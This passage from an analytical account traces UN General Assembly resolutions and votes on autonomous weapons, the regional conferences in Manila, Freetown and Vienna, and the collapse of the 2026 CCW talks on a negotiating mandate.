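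Russia was right that the Assembly was acquiring a role of its own. A report from the Secretary-General and an item on the next year's agenda would give states a second place to discuss autonomous weapons, despite the first operative paragraph's wording on Geneva. China abstained partly for this reason. It also complained that the text confused "autonomous weapons systems" with "lethal" ones, which it considered the proper subject. India voted against the resolution, objecting that parallel processes duplicate work, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). South Africa supported the resolution but abstained on the request for a report, citing the cost and the work already under way in Geneva.

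Several states that shared the concern about the forum still voted in favour. The United States and Australia both opposed a parallel process but thought the Secretary-General's report could help the expert group. Poland was satisfied with the wording that tied the subject to Geneva. The sponsors' concessions to the CCW therefore seem to have won or kept votes, though they did not persuade Russia.

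The Geneva talks did not suffer immediately either. On 17 November, between the two votes in New York, the CCW's members agreed by consensus that the expert group would meet for up to 20 days over the next two years. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the group's new task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This was still not a mandate to negotiate, but Russia had not blocked it. Pressure from the Assembly may have helped, as Kmentt hoped it would, though the timing alone is not enough to show that it did.

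### The votes

The First Committee adopted the draft on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

On 22 December the full UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Since the November vote, Niger had moved from opposition to abstention, and Madagascar and South Sudan from support to abstention. The rest of the fall in support was due to lower turnout, as ten fewer states voted.

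Some states voted for the resolution without supporting a treaty. The United States and Australia, for example, had told the committee that it was too early to negotiate one. At the end of 2023 Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 countries that wanted a treaty, well below the 152 that backed the resolution.

In the committee, 29 of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states voted in favour and none voted against or abstained. The other four, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada and Venezuela, do not appear in the roll call. Antigua and Barbuda was a sponsor, so its absence is hardly evidence of opposition.

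This result is weak evidence that the San José and Port of Spain conferences had an effect, because all eleven Southeast Asian states also voted in favour, six weeks before their region's first conference. Of those eleven, only the Philippines had signed the 2022 statement. The resolution was evidently mild enough for states to support it even when their region had held no meeting. The sponsor list is better evidence of the conferences' effect, because sponsoring takes more commitment than voting and was much more common in the Caribbean than in Southeast Asia.

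The region was less united on the paragraph that named the conferences. The committee kept it by 147 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, including Cuba and Nicaragua. Neither appears to have explained its abstention, but both had endorsed the Belén Communiqué, so they are unlikely to have been objecting to Costa Rica's meeting. Iran complained that the paragraph cited an event, which Iran did not name, that "intentionally excludes certain member States". It also objected to citing regional events in a global document. The paragraph also praised the Hague summit, so a state that disliked the summit could not vote for the regional conferences alone.

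Support from states outside the CCW mattered more for Austria's argument about a second forum. Indonesia called the resolution "a crucial step" towards a dialogue that included non-members like itself. Egypt called the progress in Geneva "quite minimal", blamed states that believed they could keep their dominance in the technology, and wanted the work to continue under the UN.

### Manila, 13–14 December

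The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs hosted the fourth of the five conferences, in Makati, Metro Manila, after the committee's vote and before the Assembly's. The resolution's text was settled by then and doesn't mention the meeting. Any Philippine influence on the text must have come through the country's role as an early sponsor.

The conference was meant to bring Indo-Pacific governments into a debate that, in the hosts' view, had gone on largely without them. On the conference website, the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs cited the earlier regional meetings in Costa Rica and Luxembourg and argued that Indo-Pacific perspectives deserved the same attention. The organisers therefore saw their conference as part of a wider series, whether or not Austria had encouraged them to hold it.

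More than 30 countries sent representatives, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023). Manalo urged them to "shape the trajectory of international discourse" on the weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu of the UN also spoke, according to UNODA's *We are facing unprecedented technological change* (2023). Over two days, participants including lawyers, campaigners, defence officials and industry representatives discussed the ethical, economic, social and humanitarian effects of autonomy in weapons.

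Manalo's language was milder than it had been in New York. BusinessWorld's *Philippines bats for rules on ethical use of autonomous weapon systems* quotes Manalo backing "ethical rules for the responsible use of such technologies", building on existing treaties and UN work. This wording is closer to that of the Hague summit than to a demand for negotiations. It may have suited a mixed audience, but one passage is not enough to show that the Philippines had changed its position.

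The meeting does not appear to have produced a joint declaration like those adopted in San José and Port of Spain. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' closing statement, *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023), presented the result as a call to give the region a greater say. In *Welcome Remarks*, Manalo also greeted delegates from outside the region, but it is unclear whether any were Austrian.

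The Philippines continued the discussion in Geneva on 4 March 2024 with an event alongside the expert group's first session of the year. The Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva reported in *Philippines elevates voices from Indo-Pacific on the issue of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) that its ambassador, Carlos Sorreta, described the Indo-Pacific as a "region of high tension" with flash points across it.

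## Freetown, Vienna and the later resolutions, from April 2024

### Freetown, 17–18 April

Sierra Leone held the last of the five conferences, for the 15 states that then belonged to the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). It was the first African regional meeting on autonomous weapons. Only four African states had joined Austria's 2022 statement, so a West African declaration could fill one of the largest gaps in support for new rules.

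Sierra Leone's diplomats in Geneva led the preparations. They briefed the other ECOWAS ambassadors there about two weeks beforehand, according to *Sierra Leone Embassy In Switzerland Hosts Ambassadors In Prep For Regional Conference* (2024), published by Sierra Leone's Permanent Mission in Geneva. Their partner was the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, a civil society organisation.

President Julius Maada Bio opened the meeting with an argument about West Africa's security. Bio (2024), in *Keynote Address by His Excellency Brigadier General (Retired) Dr. Julius Maada Bio*, warned that autonomous weapons are easy to copy and transfer, so insurgents, terrorists and criminals could use them against "already fragile societies". Sierra Leone had lived through a civil war, and he did not want later generations to face another. He also feared an arms race and doubted that anyone would answer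 for what the weapons did. He gave no example of an armed group that already had such weapons, but his argument was about prevention and did not need one. He said West African governments should help to write global rules and not be "mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them".

In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), known as the Freetown Communiqué, delegates committed themselves to "support the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" with prohibitions and regulations on autonomous weapons. They described meaningful human control as critical and warned that criminal networks and armed groups might trade in the weapons. They also noted the Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM Declaration by name, which the General Assembly had not done in resolution 78/241.

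Their commitments were less specific than the Caribbean ones. The delegates did not choose a forum for the negotiations or say which weapons a treaty should prohibit, although they noted Guterres's call to ban those that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. They promised to keep working towards a common regional position. They also recalled that in Geneva in 2021 the African Group at the UN had already demanded a treaty.

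It is unclear which ECOWAS members took part, because the delegates issued the communiqué as "representatives of ECOWAS Member States" and did not list their countries. This Day SL's *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that ECOWAS foreign ministers attended. The African Union sent a director, whose speech appears in Bah (2024), *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah*. Attendance matters because Mali, which still belonged to ECOWAS, had voted against the 2023 resolution, and Niger had opposed it in the committee. Both governments had announced in January 2024 that they were leaving the bloc. The communiqué is therefore poor evidence that either had come to support a treaty.

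No Austrian delegation appears in Bio's speech, the communiqué or *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*, an account by the British campaign group Article 36, whose director spoke on one of the panels. Bio presented the meeting as a response to Guterres's 2023 policy paper and said that the Latin American and Caribbean states had encouraged Sierra Leone. He did not mention Austria, but said that Sierra Leone had played "a pivotal role in drafting" the resolution that Austria had led. So the two governments were already partners in New York, whether or not Austria had any part in the Freetown meeting.

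### Vienna, 29–30 April

Eleven days after the Freetown conference, Austria opened its own conference in the Hofburg palace. More than 1,000 people came, including delegates from 144 states. Austria gave several earlier hosts prominent places in the programme.

Costa Rica had the closest ties to the organisers. Vindobona's *Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) reports that Schallenberg met Arnoldo André Tinoco, Costa Rica's foreign minister, shortly before the conference and discussed joint work on disarmament. According to Vindobona's *Austrian and Costa Rican Foreign Ministers Celebrate 150 Years of Diplomatic Relations*, the two countries had signed a partnership agreement in 2021, before the San José meeting, with disarmament as one of its priorities.

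The programme appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. André Tinoco sat with Schallenberg on the first ministerial panel, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Musa Kabba, spoke on the second. Four expert panels followed, each with one Austrian moderator and one from another government. Guillermet-Fernández, by then Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, moderated one with Kmentt. Robert Karoma of Sierra Leone's Geneva mission moderated another with Bilgeri, and Jan Michael Gomez of the Philippine foreign ministry moderated a third. The fourth foreign moderator came from the Netherlands, which had hosted the Hague summit. Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago made statements from the floor but did not moderate.

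The arrangement let Austria present the treaty as a concern of several continents. It also shows that diplomats from the two countries' Geneva missions worked together within days of the Freetown meeting, but it is not evidence that Austria had asked Sierra Leone, or any other host, to hold a conference.

Kmentt closed the event by reading out a chair's summary, according to Ethik und Militär. In the part that Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes, Austria affirmed "our strong commitment to work with urgency" for "an international legal instrument". Such a summary commits nobody, because the host writes it on its own authority and delegates do not negotiate its wording or vote on it. The governments at San José, Port of Spain and Freetown had agreed to their texts, although those had no legal force either.

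This form suited the conference because Russia, China and the United States all spoke in Vienna, and a text that needed their agreement would probably have contained much less. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, reports that most of the states represented favoured negotiating a treaty, while Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to keep the discussion in the CCW. Austria could describe a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach without settling that dispute.

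States could associate themselves with the summary, a political endorsement that creates no legal duty. By the time of the remarks in Austria (2025), 40 had done so. The 2022 statement had been joined by 70 states, but it did not call for a treaty, so the lower figure is not evidence that Austria had lost support.

### The Secretary-General's report

Austria sent the summary to Guterres for the report that the Assembly had requested in resolution 78/241. It added its own submission, writing that the five regional conferences had shown both worldwide interest in regulating autonomous weapons and "regional leadership" on the subject.

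This is fair as a claim about interest, since five governments on four continents had each held a meeting. "Regional leadership" fits the three meetings that produced a joint declaration better than those in Luxembourg and Manila, which apparently did not. Austria named none of the declarations, although they were its best evidence that whole regions wanted a treaty. The looser wording let it cite all five meetings together.

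Austria was much more direct about its own aims. It wanted a treaty and called 2026 "an appropriate target date" for finishing one. On the day the Freetown conference opened, the Austrian parliament had adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a treaty. Austria wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, in addition to its proposed ban based on human dignity.

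The Secretary-General's report gave the Assembly views from well beyond the CCW's members. Klare (2024) reports in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that many governments and organisations used their submissions to complain that the Geneva expert group had achieved too little. Some also thought it had neglected the moral objections to letting machines kill. Austria and its partners could now cite these views in support of a second resolution.

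### The 2024 resolution

The First Committee adopted resolution 79/62 on 5 November 2024, and the full UN General Assembly followed on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In the preamble, the Assembly acknowledged the "important contribution" of conferences led by states. It named the latest ones, in the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria, along with a South Korean summit on military AI that followed up the one in The Hague. All five regional hosts had now appeared in a resolution, but the Assembly again left out what the governments had agreed at the meetings.

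Its members also noted Guterres's "repeated calls" to conclude negotiations on a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. This recorded the calls without endorsing them, and nothing in the operative part started negotiations.

Some of the new wording came closer to the conferences' demands. The Assembly highlighted international cooperation and "capacity-building" to help developing countries take part in the talks. CARICOM had asked for money, technical help and training for this purpose, and resolution 78/241 had not mentioned such support. Concern about the weapons reaching "non-State actors" now extended to "unauthorized recipients", which is close to the Caribbean concern about diversion. The list of applicable law now included international criminal law, which the Freetown delegates had wanted to strengthen and Austria had mentioned in its submission.

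These are better matches than any in the 2023 text, because they were absent then and appeared after the conferences had raised them. They still do not prove influence. Requests for capacity-building are common in UN resolutions, "unauthorized recipients" is a stock phrase in arms control, and dozens of governments, any of which could have proposed the same changes, had submitted views in the meantime.

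The main practical result was the Assembly's decision to hold two days of "open informal consultations" in New York in 2025, to discuss the Secretary-General's report and proposals that the expert group had not examined in detail. Every UN member could take part, as could the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies. This partly met the demand of the Caribbean and West African governments outside the CCW for a more inclusive forum.

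The sponsors again avoided competing openly with the Geneva talks. The consultations were to support the expert group's mandate and, if possible, follow one of its meetings, and the group's chair would brief participants. The Assembly also urged the group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025" and encouraged more states to join the CCW or attend as observers.

Kmentt told Klare that governments needed to "elevate the issue much higher on the political agenda". Kmentt thought the expert group should move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible, but that momentum also had to come from other forums such as the Assembly. Kmentt regretted that the final text allowed for only two days and did not focus more explicitly on drafting international rules. This suggests that Austria had wanted a stronger text but settled for what its partners and the wider membership would accept. Stop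 Killer Robots was also dissatisfied, calling the resolution a "small step" because it did not open negotiations.

### Two days in New York, May 2025

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) puts attendance at 96 states, well below the 144 in Vienna. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that many of the 96 called for a treaty, and that most of those that did wanted a strict ban on unpredictable weapons. A ban on such weapons was one of the two prohibitions in the CARICOM Declaration.

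In one session, governments that had hosted the regional and global conferences gave briefings on them. Austria described the attendance at the Vienna conference and the chair's summary, and argued that the two days in New York had shown the urgency of starting treaty negotiations. In its opening remarks, it had credited the regional meetings, the American declaration and the military AI summits with "creating momentum for the regulation" of autonomous weapons, although the declaration and the summits did not seek new law.

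The campaigners used the same session to press for a treaty. In *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS*, Seyer (2025) spoke for the Austrian branch of Stop Killer Robots and called the New York meeting "a turning point in global diplomacy" because every state could be heard. That description is hard to defend in hindsight, as the next resolution did not provide for another such meeting.

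The talks did cover subjects that had received little attention in Geneva. Austria described the spread of the weapons to armed groups and criminal organisations as one of the most neglected risks. It asked whether export controls could work or whether states had to act while companies were still developing the technology, and suggested the UN's protocol on illicit firearms as a possible point of reference. CARICOM's security agency had made a similar comparison with firearms in 2023. Austria also asked which human rights problems a CCW treaty would leave unsolved, a question that matters for policing and borders.

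### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

Austria and 20 other states submitted the next draft, L.41, to the UN General Assembly on 14 October 2025. It dropped the regional conferences, which had been in the text for two years, and did not mention Vienna. The omission may mean little, because the 2024 resolution had listed only the "latest" meetings and the new draft recalled both earlier resolutions.

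| Resolution | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Conferences named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | The Hague, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Philippines, Sierra Leone, Austria, South Korea |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | None in draft L.41 |

The draft was also cautious in other ways. It encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" without setting a date or place. It asked the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", the closest any of the three texts came to asking for negotiations. The 2024 resolution had noted Guterres's calls to "conclude" a treaty, but the new draft noted his calls to "commence" talks on one and added his remark that the work in Geneva was moving in the right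 direction. In October the list of applicable law still included international criminal law, but the version the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December omits it.

By the committee vote, the draft had 31 sponsors, compared with 43 in 2023. Four of the five conference hosts were sponsors, but Luxembourg was not. Most of the decline was among European states. Latin America and the Caribbean had 12 sponsors, one more than in 2023. Within that group, the number from CARICOM, which had risen after the Port of Spain conference, fell from five to two, Barbados and Trinidad and Tobago. Africa again had two sponsors, Sierra Leone and Cabo Verde, both ECOWAS members, and the Philippines was still the only sponsor from Southeast Asia. The sponsor list shows no sign that the Manila and Freetown conferences strengthened support for Austria's initiative.

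The voting record in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows a more serious loss. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against this one with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Argentina and Nicaragua abstained, although all 33 states in their region had reportedly endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which made a much stronger demand for a treaty. Mali did not oppose the resolution or abstain, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

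When the First Committee took up the subject again in 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than the year before and almost the same number as in 2023.

### The Geneva review conference, November 2026

By then, attention had returned to the CCW, whose expert group had to finish before the convention's review conference in November. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September the 128 parties agreed on a text defining the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states that then favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. Austria had an experienced representative in Geneva, where Kmentt had become its ambassador to the UN.

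At the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty within one year. Most states wanted the mandate, but it required consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that an all-night session ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections.

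The parties agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, leaving open whether it will be legally binding. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, said they would start drafting it over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The agreement goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, under which the expert group worked only on the "elements" of an instrument, but Russia or any other member can still block the instrument in 2028. Guterres's target of a treaty by 2026 could no longer be met. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing".

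The seven leading states were Austria, five states that by Kmentt's account had worked with it on the General Assembly resolutions, and Panama, which had been its partner in the Human Rights Council in 2022. None of the five regional conference hosts was among them. Brazil, Mexico and Panama had endorsed the Belén Communiqué, but the group included no Caribbean or West African state.

Support was much wider than those seven. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total as of halfway through the conference. Of the 98, Brazil, Mexico and Panama had also joined one of the three regional declarations, but it is uncertain how many others had.

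A partial check comes from September 2025, when 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to start negotiations on the basis of its draft text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 12 of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, including Costa Rica, but no member of CARICOM. Sierra Leone was the only ECOWAS member to join. Luxembourg also joined, but the Philippines did not.

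The count understates support for a treaty, since a government could want one without joining that statement. Non-membership of the CCW does not fully explain the gaps, because Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand joined the statement as observers. Membership mattered more in November 2026, when only the convention's parties could decide. Nine CARICOM members were still outside the CCW in March 2025, and any that had not joined by then had no part in the decision.
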